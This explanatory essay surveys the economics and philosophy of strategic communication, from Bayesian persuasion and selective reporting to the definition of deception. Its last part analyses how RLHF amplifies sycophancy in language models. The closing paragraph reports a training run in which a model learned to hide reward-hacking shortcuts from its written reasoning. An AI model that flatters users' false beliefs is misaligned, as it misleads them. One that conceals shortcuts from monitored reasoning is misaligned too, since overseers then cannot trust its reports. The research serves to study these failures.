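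This kind of persuasion depends on how the listener's response changes with their belief. The judge's verdict changes abruptly at 50%, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge's belief falls from 30% to 0, but gains a conviction when it rises from 30% to 50%. In general, one can plot the sender's payoff against the listener's belief and draw the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that lies on or above the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the best average payoff the sender can get. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 50%, so its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6.

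An adviser on commission cannot gain this way, because the client's investment rises in step with expected quality. The average investment is 0.5 however the adviser designs the evidence. An adviser with a fixed bias does best by committing to exact reports. Votes, verdicts and purchases are more like the prosecutor's case, because each involves a threshold.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that closer agreement between the two sides can reduce communication, whereas in cheap talk it usually increases it. For example, a judge willing to convict at a 30% chance of guilt would be closer to the prosecutor's wishes, but would convict everyone by default, so the prosecutor would want no investigation.

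### What the prosecutor has to commit to

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions only by committing to the investigation and to an honest report of its result. If the prosecutor could call any result incriminating, they always would, and the judge would learn nothing and acquit everyone.

Some weaker forms of commitment are enough. If the prosecutor could hide a result but not falsify it, and the judge knew which investigation had taken place, unravelling would lead to the same verdicts. The prosecutor also wouldn't want to order extra tests after seeing the result. More evidence could only put a conviction at risk, and it couldn't change an acquittal, because the judge already knows that a cleared defendant is innocent.

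Kamenica and Gentzkow give several examples of institutions that create something close to this commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft-drink company that holds a public taste test lets its audience see both the test and the result. In each case, the sender can still choose a test that suits them, but they may not fully control the evidence, since an unexpected witness can come forward.

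*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines unreliable commitment. In its model, an official report follows the announced procedure with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the sender wants. In the prosecutor example, if the prosecutor fabricates a fifth of reports and these always incriminate the defendant, the prosecutor can still get 60 convictions per 100 defendants. But the genuine investigations must then be more reliable to make up for the fabricated reports, incriminating no more than 2/7 of the innocent. If the prosecutor fabricates more than 3/7 of reports, even perfect investigations cannot make up for them, and convictions fall to zero.

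The design is also fragile because it only just brings the judge to the threshold for conviction. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%, then on average at least half of those convicted and at most half of those acquitted are guilty, so the overall share of guilty defendants could be anything from 20% to 70%. Suppose the prosecutor guessed 30% and chose the investigation that incriminates 3/7 of the innocent. If the true share was 20%, an incriminated defendant would be guilty with a probability of only about 37%, and the judge would convict no one.

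### Showing the best results

A sender may also have many genuine results and show only the best. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) asked whether this harms a listener who knows about the selection. They compared a listener who sees n random results with one who sees the n highest of a larger number, k, and knows k.

Suppose the sender shows one result, equal to the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the sender picks the best of k results, its noise is higher on average, but a listener who knows k can subtract that average. The listener's remaining error depends on how much the noise in the best result varies between sets of k results. The table gives the standard deviation of this error for three kinds of noise.

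| Distribution of the noise | Random result | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Gumbel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.28 |

With normal noise, selection helps the listener. The best of 100 results is as informative as the average of about five random ones, because the highest value in a large normal sample is nearly the same every time. With exponential noise, extreme values are more common, so the top result is less predictable than a random one and selection harms the listener. Selection makes no difference only when the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is longer than its lower one.

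Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for whether a larger k helps the listener when the speaker reports one result chosen from k. If F is the probability that the noise falls below a given level, a larger k always helps the listener if log(−log F) is concave and always harms them if it is convex. For the Gumbel distribution it is a straight line, so k makes no difference. As k grows without limit, the listener can infer the true value exactly if the noise is normal, but exponential noise leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 1.28.

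The listener knows about the selection and corrects for it, but a heavy upper tail makes the correction less precise. A heavy tail does harm for a different reason under Goodhart's law.

The benefit depends on knowing k, the number of results the sender chose from. A listener who mistakes the best of 100 results for a random one overestimates the true value by 2.5 standard deviations if the noise is normal and by 4.2 if it is exponential. With normal noise, a listener who knows that the sender picked the best result, but thinks it was the best of 10, still overestimates by about 1 standard deviation. So the same true result, selected the same way, can leave one listener better informed than a random result would and badly mislead another.

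How the sender selects results also matters. With normally distributed noise, a listener gains from seeing the best of a fixed number of results but loses from seeing only results above a fixed level, even if they know the rule. Results above a fixed level tend to lie just above it across a wide range of true values, so those values are hard to tell apart. A journal that printed only effects above a certain size would harm its readers in this way.

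The theory can justify letting exam candidates choose which questions to answer. If the noise in their performance is roughly normal, an examiner learns more about their ability from their best answers than from the same number of answers to random questions, provided the examiner knows how many questions they had to choose from. A listener can likewise save time by having a sender gather many results and report only one, as long as the results are easy to gather and the tail of the distribution is thin.

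### Lies, evasions and partial truths

People may also feel less guilty about withholding or selecting facts than about lying. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) ran three experiments with 3,615 participants to compare a direct lie with three ways of evading the truth.

The state was the colour of a segment on a wheel with 11 red and 9 blue segments. Senders always earned more if the receiver guessed red, while receivers earned more for guessing correctly. Senders learned the colour 70% of the time. They had a choice only if they knew that it was blue, and could then either say so or send one other message, which depended on the group they were in:

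- a direct lie, "The state is Red";
- feigned ignorance, "I don't know the colour of the state";
- a partial truth, that red had been more likely than blue;
- silence.

In the three groups without the direct lie, uninformed senders automatically sent the evasive message, so a receiver could not tell whether the sender had something to hide. The partial truth was accurate, since most of the wheel was red, but a sender who had seen a blue segment knew it was irrelevant.

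Senders deceived significantly more often when they could tell a partial truth or stay silent than when they had to lie directly. They did not expect evasion to work better, and if anything thought receivers would be more likely to guess red after a direct lie. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that many people will give up some expected profit to avoid lying outright. They do so partly because of how they look to others. When senders knew that the receiver would find out what they had done, the gap shrank, although they still used the partial truth significantly more often than the lie.

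Among a separate group of receivers, the direct lie persuaded the most people to guess red, and the partial truth persuaded significantly more than feigned ignorance or silence. Receivers expected senders to be equally deceptive in all four groups, so Alempaki and colleagues conclude that receivers took the messages at face value.

The success of the direct lie is weak evidence for this, because a careful receiver would also have trusted it more than an evasive message. If half of the senders who see blue deceive, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of 60% after "The state is Red" but only 50% after an evasive message. The evasive messages provide better evidence. Receivers were more likely to guess red after a partial truth than after a claim of ignorance or silence, even though all three justify the same belief if senders are equally likely to deceive with each.

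### What a fact-check tests

Alempaki and colleagues, like Sobel, distinguish lies from deception. They call a message deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another message the sender could have sent. Someone who checks statements one at a time is testing for lies. In the experiment, this person would have caught the direct lie and could have caught feigned ignorance by finding out what the sender knew, but would have passed the partial truth, which persuaded more people than feigned ignorance did.

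The prosecutor's reports and the best of 100 genuine results would also pass a fact-check. To judge their effect on belief, a checker would need to know how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, or how many results the sender chose from. Neither fact appears in the statements, though a public register of trials can supply the number of results.

Checking single statements can still lead an adviser on commission to reveal everything, provided the client knows that the adviser has evidence and treats silence as bad news. When clients don't treat silence this way, stricter checks may just lead senders to evade instead of lying. Alempaki and colleagues' experiments cannot show how many senders would switch, because each sender had only one way to deceive.

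## How listeners adjust and what happens to shared meaning

If an adviser always overstates a project's quality by 0.1 and the client always subtracts 0.1, the exaggeration does the client no harm. This arrangement could not last in the cheap-talk game, because the adviser could exaggerate a little more without penalty. If each further exaggeration carries a penalty for the sender, the two sides can settle on a fixed correction, and words still carry information even though their meaning has shifted.

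### When lies have a cost

Kartik added a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's game. It may be a penalty, such as a fine after a random tax audit, or the work of falsifying a company's accounts, or just a dislike of lying. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, give an example in which the cost grows with the square of the lie. If an adviser with bias b claims m when the quality is q, and the client invests y, the adviser loses:

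(y − q − b)² + k(m − q)²

The number k measures how heavily lies are penalised. A tiny lie carries almost no penalty, so the adviser would always exaggerate a little if the client believed the claims. Suppose that the adviser's claims exceed the quality by v and the client subtracts v. If the adviser raises a claim slightly further, the investment rises by the same amount. The adviser gains 2b per unit from the larger investment and loses 2kv per unit from the larger penalty, so the two balance when v = b/k.

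With b = 0.04 and k = 0.5, the adviser exaggerates by 0.08. An adviser who sees a quality of 0.60 says "0.68", and the client subtracts the exaggeration and invests 0.60. The client isn't misled, but the adviser still bears the penalty for lying. The adviser cannot do better by reporting the true quality, because a client who heard "0.60" would invest only 0.52.

Advisers with the worst projects exaggerate less. If the quality is zero, the client will recognise this anyway, so the adviser has no reason to pay for a lie. The exaggeration therefore starts at zero and climbs towards b/k as quality rises. If m(q) is the claim at quality q and m′(q) is its slope, the exact condition is:

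m′(q) × k × (m(q) − q) = b

A share price has no upper limit, so an analyst could exaggerate in this way at any price, and every forecast would reveal the analyst's exact information. An adviser using a scale that ends at 1 cannot claim more than 1. Kartik proved that messages on such a scale cannot reveal everything, however large the penalty for lying. Advisers with ordinary projects still reveal the projects' quality, but those with the best projects all make the highest claim. The table shows the model's results for a bias of 0.04.

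| Cost of lying, k | Claim when quality is 0.5 | Qualities at which advisers claim 1 | Client's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | Above 0.94 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | Above 0.90 | 0.00008 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | Above 0.62 | 0.0018 |
| 0 (cheap talk) | Any wording would do | None in particular | 0.0132 |

The highest claim can be worded in many ways, so the advisers who make it can still divide into groups. With k = 0.1 there are two groups, one below a quality of 0.73 and one above it. They might say "excellent" and "truly excellent", but neither phrase means what it would mean from an honest speaker.

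Even a modest cost of lying greatly reduces the client's loss, and it also helps the adviser who bears it. With k = 0.5, the adviser loses 0.0048 on most projects, compared with an average of 0.0148 in cheap talk. The cost also affects whether the client should listen to the adviser or let the adviser choose the investment. A client who lets the adviser choose loses b², or 0.0016, which is much less than the loss from listening to cheap talk but more than the loss from listening when k is 0.5 or more.

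Kartik cites experiments, including Uri Gneezy's from 2005, that suggest people have an intrinsic aversion to lying even when no message carries a penalty. Alempaki and colleagues' experiments also suggest this. But most of the truthful messages in Lafky and colleagues' experiment also served the sender, so counting honest messages overstates the aversion. A dislike of stating falsehoods does little to stop someone who can mislead with a partial truth. The experiments support a k above zero for many people, but do not show how large it is.

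### Listeners who take claims literally

Claims can inflate even if lying costs nothing, provided that some listeners believe what they hear. Suppose that an analyst makes a forecast to a whole market and cares only about the average response. A share α of investors take the forecast literally, and the others know the analyst's habits and work out the true value, x. The analyst wants the average valuation to be b above the true value. Since the sophisticated investors stay at x, the believers have to overshoot by b/α, so the analyst announces:

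m = x + b/α

The average response is then α(x + b/α) + (1 − α)x, which equals x + b. Kartik and colleagues point out that the analyst gets exactly the response they want, however few believers there are. But each believer is misled more when there are fewer of them. If the analyst wants the average valuation to be 2 dollars too high, the forecast is 4 dollars too high when half of investors are believers and 20 dollars too high when a tenth are.

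If one investor in a hundred took the analyst's claims at face value, the forecast would be 200 dollars too high, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing it. The model also covers listeners who are only partly naive and discount a claim somewhat, but only if their estimates keep rising without limit as the claim rises. If there is a limit to what they will believe, the analyst again cannot keep inflating the forecast and so can no longer reveal everything to the sophisticated investors.

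A sender who faces one listener, and doesn't know whether that listener is credulous, can't plan around the average response of many listeners. The sender then exaggerates so much that a credulous listener would go further than even the sender wants. Claiming slightly more would improve a sophisticated listener's response and worsen a credulous listener's, and the sender exaggerates to the point where these effects balance. With squared losses, the exaggeration starts at b in the lowest state and rises towards b/α, where b is the gap between the responses the sender and the listener want, and α is the probability that the listener is credulous. This happens even if the listener isn't credulous, as long as the sender thinks they might be.

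Credulous listeners also remove a sender's reason to become more trustworthy. In ordinary cheap talk, a biased adviser suffers from not being believed, so a bank has reason to separate its analysts from colleagues who profit from share sales. If some investors take forecasts literally, the bank gains from misleading them and may not separate its analysts voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues argue that legally requiring the separation would protect credulous investors without affecting the others. They cite studies in which investors differed systematically in how they responded to the same recommendation. This fits their model, though investors could differ for reasons other than credulity.

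### When the listener does not know the motive

A listener has to know the direction of a bias to correct for it. A patient may not know whether a doctor recommends a drug because it works or because its maker pays the doctor. Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that the patient may never learn the truth about the drug, however much the doctor says about it.

In their model, the state is either 0 or 1. The sender receives an endless series of private signals, each right 75% of the time, and sends "0" or "1" after each. An honest sender passes on every signal, while a malevolent sender, who wants the listener to get the state wrong, reverses every signal. The listener knows how accurate the signals are but not which kind of sender is speaking.

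| | Share of "1" messages if the state is 1 | Share of "1" messages if the state is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sender | 75% | 25% |
| Malevolent sender | 25% | 75% |

Suppose that 75% of the messages are "1". Either the state is 1 and the sender is honest, or the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent. More messages would establish the 75% more precisely, but both explanations predict it equally well. Let λ be the listener's prior probability that the sender is honest, and ω the prior probability that the state is 1. Bayes' rule gives:

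P(state is 1 | 75% ones) = λω / [λω + (1 − λ)(1 − ω)]

If the listener began with no view about the state, ω is 1/2 and the result is λ, so after endless messages they believe the sender's claim as much as they trusted the sender at the start. Two listeners who both began at 50%, but trusted the sender at 0.8 and 0.2, end up at 80% and 20%. They now disagree about the facts, even though they heard the same messages and reasoned correctly.

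A sender who only wants one particular action needs a different method. A paid doctor who wants patients to take the drug whether or not it works can ignore the signals and send "1" at random 75% of the time. Sending "1" every time would reveal that the doctor is dishonest, because an honest doctor's messages would never all be the same. If 25% of the messages are "1", the patient can be sure that the doctor is honest and the drug does not work. A patient who initially gave a 50% chance that the drug works and a 50% chance that the doctor is honest will raise the drug's chance of working to 2/3 if 75% of the messages are "1".

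Cheng and Hsiaw call this doublespeak. It requires one kind of sender to produce the pattern that the other kind would produce in the opposite state. A malevolent sender who reversed only nine signals in ten would send "1" 30% of the time in state 1 and 70% of the time in state 0. An honest sender produces neither figure, so the listener would eventually identify both the sender and the state. The malevolent sender would do better to match the honest pattern exactly. Equilibria with doublespeak exist whenever only one of the two possible kinds of sender wants listeners to be right. If neither kind wants that, listeners learn nothing.

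More messages can make things worse. Suppose a listener thinks both states are equally likely and puts the chance that the sender is honest at 80%. A single "1" raises their probability of state 1 to 65%, and an endless series of messages, 75% of which are "1", raises it to 80%. If the sender is malevolent, the longer series has made the listener more confident in the wrong answer. A policymaker who trusts the sender less than the public does might therefore prefer to limit how much the sender can say.

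In the paper's first version, *Bayesian Doublespeak* (2022), Cheng and Hsiaw note that listeners can do worse than by ignoring every message. For example, if listeners think 80% of such senders are honest when only 20% are, those who follow the messages are right 20% of the time, while guessing would make them right half the time. The harm comes from misplaced trust, since a listener who knew the true share of honest senders could ignore the messages or reverse them.

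The model covers only one question, so the deadlock is harder to break than it would often be in real life. A listener who follows the same sender through many questions, and sometimes finds out the answer, can learn which kind of sender it is.

### Senders that learn from the response

A sender can also adapt to listeners by repeating whatever has worked, without any theory of how they think. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied such a sender, a simple program that learns from rewards. In their main simulations, the state is one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and there are 21 messages. The program keeps an estimate of the payoff for every pair of state and message, and updates it after each use. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the current state, but occasionally tries one at random. At every step, the listener knows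 how the program currently chooses messages, so they don't have to learn, and they choose the average state given the message they receive.

If the program's goal matches the listener's, babbling cannot last. Suppose the program happens to send one message slightly more often when the state is 0.9. The listener's action after that message then moves slightly towards 0.9. This raises the payoff from sending the message in that state, so the program sends it there more often. The message now has a lower payoff in other states, so the program stops sending it in those states.

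The process can stop short of full revelation. Calvano and colleagues proved that in any language the program can settle on, the middle state has its own message, only neighbouring states share a message, and adjacent groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the least informative language of this kind has groups of 1, 2, 3 and 4 states on each side of the middle. The uncertainty left within the groups is about 2% of the original variance, so the program achieves at least 98% of the gain from full revelation over saying nothing. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

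The researchers ran the program 1,000 times from a babbling start and 1,000 times from a fully revealing one. It achieved between 98.0% and 99.7% of the surplus. The random trials partly explain the shortfall. Because the listener knows that any message might be a trial, it acts a little more cautiously than the message suggests. The program then gains by exaggerating, and states near the ends of the scale come to share messages. When the researchers reduced the randomness very slowly, the program nearly always reached full revelation.

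Calvano and colleagues proved that the language never settles if the program wants higher actions than the listener does and the gap, called the bias, is more than half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025. They then simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The highest states came to share one or a few messages. Below them, nearly every state had its own message at any given moment, but those messages kept changing.

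The meanings of the messages shift in a cycle. In each of the lower states, the program does better with the message it currently uses for a higher state, so it switches, and the listener reinterprets that message. Eventually the program uses the lowest message only when it tries messages at random. The listener then learns nothing from that message and responds with an action near the middle. This action suits states near the middle, so the program starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

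This resembles the proxy treadmill, except that the listener stays well informed. In simulations at two levels of bias, both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's game. In the continuous version of that game, this equilibrium has only two messages at either level. The proof shows only that no stable language exists, so the evidence that cycling helps the listener comes from the simulations.

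The result depends heavily on the listener keeping up with the program. Calvano and colleagues found that it also holds if the listener has to learn but learns faster than the program. They conjecture that a slower listener would be less well informed, because the program would keep adjusting to outdated reactions, and that the language might collapse into babbling.

Even without a collapse, the advantage could disappear within a few shifts. Neighbouring states are 0.05 apart, so a listener whose reading of the messages is n shifts out of date misjudges the state by roughly 0.05n and loses roughly (0.05n)². After four shifts the loss is about 0.04, more than the 0.031 lost in the best two-message equilibrium with a bias of 0.1. After six shifts it is about 0.09, roughly the same as if the listener had heard nothing.

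Messages can become inflated even when they have no meaning of their own, but people find the resulting language hard to follow. In further simulations, Calvano and colleagues either gave the program a small penalty for departing from a message's literal meaning or assumed that some listeners took messages at face value. The same patterns appeared, but the program now settled on the natural vocabulary. A few literal-minded listeners can therefore help to anchor a language, although inflated language also misleads them.

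### Does deception end once listeners expect it?

Suppose an adviser reports a quality of 0.60 as 0.68, and the client subtracts 0.08. The adviser has lied, but the client's belief is exactly right, so in Sobel's terms this is lying without deception. The firefly from Davis's essay is a harder case, because the prey's correction is right on average but still leaves the prey exposed to the predator.

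| | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a flash | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| After a flash, if only mates have flashed so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After a flash, once prey have adjusted to imitators | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The first predators to imitate the flash clearly deceived their prey. When the prey saw the flash, their estimate of the probability that a predator was present fell from 1/6 to 0, even though one was there. After the prey adjust, a predator's flash raises that estimate from 1/6 to 1/3. The flash still lures them, but it also makes their estimate of the danger more accurate.

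The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in the book *Signals* (2010), would still call the flash deceptive. He defines a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. The predator's flash is misleading because it raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when no mate is there.

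Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, challenge Skyrms's definition with a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find it empty, so the probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does the probability that it is under the second. One of those possibilities is false, and its probability has risen, so seeing the empty cup counts as misleading on Skyrms's definition, even though it only ruled out a false possibility.

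One of Skyrms's own games raises a similar difficulty. The sender uses the same signal for two of the three states, and the listener responds with a compromise that gives the listener 8 and the sender 10. If the listener knew the state, the listener would get 10 and the sender 2. Skyrms's definition counts this as deception, but the listener averages 8.7 over all three states, compared with 6.7 without signals. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects more generally that Skyrms's definition and others like it treat some perfectly cooperative signalling as manipulation.

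Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Once the prey have adjusted, the flash has the same effect as the empty cup. It rules out "nothing" and leaves mates twice as likely as predators, as they were before. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the predator is being sneaky, but that its flash is no longer misleading or deceptive.

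A reader's comment under Davis's essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, contains a good counterexample. Suppose that 98% of people always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and that the other 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" The stranger is an evil liar and says yes. You now think there is a 96% chance that the stranger is good, which is what the liar wanted, but your probability that the stranger is an evil liar has also risen, from 2% to 4%. The lie has made you better informed if accuracy depends only on the probability you give to the true state, but worse informed if it also depends on how you spread the remaining probability, as it does under the squared-error measure. Fallis and Lewis leave open which kind of measure is right.

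The firefly case depends on which question the prey needs to answer, not on the choice of measure, since the flash improves the prey's probabilities for the three states by both kinds of measure. Another comment points out that the prey's belief about predators moves in the right direction but its belief about mates moves in the wrong one, and the belief about mates makes it approach. Suppose approaching a mate has a payoff of 3, approaching a predator −5 and a wasted flight −1. Before the flash, approaching has an expected value of −1/3, so the prey stays away. After the flash, the expected value is +1/3, so the prey approaches and the predator eats it. On the narrower question of whether there is a mate, the flash is misleading by any reasonable measure of accuracy.

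Fallis and Lewis later changed their view, arguing in *Animal deception and the content of signals* that mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver. They explain how with a new account of what a signal means.

Sobel, like Alempaki and colleagues, calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the listener closer to the truth, whatever the listener believed beforehand. More exactly, the belief after the deceptive message must be a mixture of the better belief and one that gives the true state zero probability. The hostile witness who sends the seeker south is deceptive under this definition, because the witness could have said "north". The sender can therefore deceive the listener in equilibrium, even if the listener understands the sender's habits perfectly.

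Judging a message against the others the sender could have sent has the advantage that a sender can always avoid deceiving. If the listener ignores every message, none is deceptive. The disadvantage is that the result depends on which other messages exist and how finely the states are divided. Suppose a predator can only imitate a mate's flash or stay dark. If it stayed dark, the prey would conclude that nothing was there, which is no closer to the truth. The flash is therefore not deceptive about which of the three states holds (mate, predator or nothing), but it is deceptive about whether there is a mate, because darkness would have given the right answer. If the predator also had a flash of its own that prey recognised, imitating a mate would be deceptive on either description. Sobel acknowledges that other definitions may suit other settings, such as those where some false beliefs are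 closer to the truth than others.

Davis cares more about what selection has favoured than about the word "deceptive". The flash exists as a signal because mates and approaching fireflies both benefit when it reveals a mate. Following work by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, Davis takes the signal's meaning from those cases of common interest. So the flash means "mate" even if predators send a third of all flashes, and a predator's flash is false. *Propositional content in signalling systems* accounts for false signals in a similar way, by defining a signal's meaning as the information it would carry at the nearest equilibrium in which each state had its own signal.

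In Davis's view, deception depends on honest use as a hole depends on the material around it. If too many flashes came from predators, prey would stop responding, and the flash would lose the meaning that predators exploit. With the payoffs above, prey stop approaching once predators send more than 3/8 of flashes. A shared meaning can therefore survive considerable deceptive use, but it needs enough senders whose interests match the listener's.

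In *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, Davis distinguishes signals shaped to reflect the facts from signals shaped to control other people's decisions. In Davis's example, a health agency advises the public against buying masks so that enough remain for doctors. The agency chooses its words for their effect on purchases, regardless of what they imply about how well masks work. Readers objected that this leaves out later effects, since the agency loses credibility and people may ignore its next message.

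A mate also flashes to control a decision, since it wants the other firefly to approach, so that aim alone doesn't distinguish it from a predator. If both were rewarded only for the accuracy of the other firefly's belief, the mate would send the same flash, but the predator would look for a signal that set it apart from mates. Under the same reward, an adviser who says "0.68" to a client who subtracts 0.08 would still say "0.68", because the client ends up with the accurate figure of 0.60 and loses nothing by the exaggeration.

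## Language models trained on approval and audience success

The program in Calvano and colleagues' simulations learned from a listener who always knew its current habits. Developers train language models on the reactions of people who lack that knowledge. Someone comparing two chatbot answers may not know which is correct and may prefer the one that agrees with them. Training on such preferences can make a model more sycophantic.

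### From comparisons to training

A language model can give many different answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. To train it on approval, developers ask raters to choose between pairs of answers. They then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(raters prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

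Here r(y) is the score of answer y. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time.

The developers then train the language model to give answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People no longer judge the answers at this stage, so any bias the reward model learned from their earlier judgements affects what the language model learns.

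Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They assume that training finds the best possible balance between a high score and staying close to the original model. The trained model's probability for each answer is then:

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. β measures optimisation pressure and is higher when the developers care less about staying close to the original model.

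Suppose a user states a false belief. The original model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the belief in the other 70%. Agreeing answers score 1, corrections score 0, and β is 1. Agreeing answers have a weight of e, or about 2.72, and corrections have a weight of 1. Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7, or about 1.52, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 0.82/1.52, or about 54%.

Shapira and colleagues proved a general formula for this change. If A is 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects, then:

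change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the original model's answers. In the example, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.36. Dividing this by 1.52 gives the increase of 24 percentage points. Agreement with a false belief rises if and only if it covaries positively with the weight e^(βr). The sign of the covariance determines whether selection helps or harms, as it does when messages are picked for their appeal.

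The size of the change also depends on how often the original model agreed. The table keeps the same scores and varies the pressure.

| Pressure, β | Agreement after training, if 1% before | Agreement after training, if 30% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 41% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 54% |
| 2 | 7% | 76% |
| 3 | 17% | 90% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly ever agrees with the false belief to begin with and is almost immune. The table suggests that this protection weakens under strong pressure.

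Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers and use the highest-scoring one. With the same scores, a system that generates four answers agrees whenever at least one of the four does, which happens 76% of the time.

### What the raters prefer

The reward model in the example scored agreeing answers 1 point higher than corrections because raters chose them 73% of the time. In practice, raters' preference varies from pair to pair. For every pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average the results. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score whenever the mean log-odds is positive.

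Raters can choose agreeing answers over corrections in most comparisons even when agreeing answers have a lower average score. Suppose that 80% of agreeing answers are mild, and raters choose them over a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% are absurd, and raters choose them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 56% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60, or about −0.24, so agreeing answers score lower on average.

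The average score predicts the direction of the change only when the pressure is weak. In this example, training slightly reduces agreement when β is below about 0.1. When β is 1, agreement rises from 30% to 44%, because training nearly eliminates the absurd answers and favours the mild ones over corrections.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may also share the user's misconception, so that a correct answer looks wrong to them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions cause much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers,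 but they have not tested this.

Raters can prefer answers that agree with a left-wing user on one prompt and answers that agree with a right-wing user on another. Collecting comparisons from both sides therefore doesn't cancel the bias towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from public test sets, including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user questioned the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

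This figure describes the reward models, not how often a chatbot is sycophantic, since the researchers requested equal numbers of both kinds of answer. To test the effect on behaviour, they drew several answers to each prompt from an ordinary language model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward model can therefore make a chatbot more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority. After full training on the reward, the language model was more sycophantic across all the prompts combined than it had been before.

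### Penalising agreement

A developer could cancel the effect by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its original level. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its corrections, the penalty is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

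In the first example, m₁ is e, m₀ is 1 and β is 1, so the penalty is 1. Agreeing answers then score 0, the same as corrections, so agreement stays at 30%. In the example with mild and absurd answers, the penalty is about 0.63, even though the agreeing answers had the lower average score.

The penalty is also minimal in that, of all the models that agree no more often than the original, the penalised one is closest to the model ordinary training would have produced. Training still favours higher-scoring corrections over lower-scoring ones, so it keeps whatever else raters liked about them. But the penalty doesn't reduce the 30% of answers that were sycophantic before training.

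A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. They did not test either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

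The formula also assumes that the developer knows when a user's belief is false and when an answer agrees with it. Developers can identify false beliefs on test questions with known answers, but not on many real questions. Agreement is hard to detect because users often only imply their views, and an answer can support a view without endorsing it, for example by mentioning only the evidence in its favour. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit them. For example, the model might stop saying "you're right" but still express agreement in a way the detector misses.

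Google has reported a similar problem with a different penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer. A shortcut here is a way of getting the reward without doing the task properly. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this happened in a small training run that did not contribute to any released model. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

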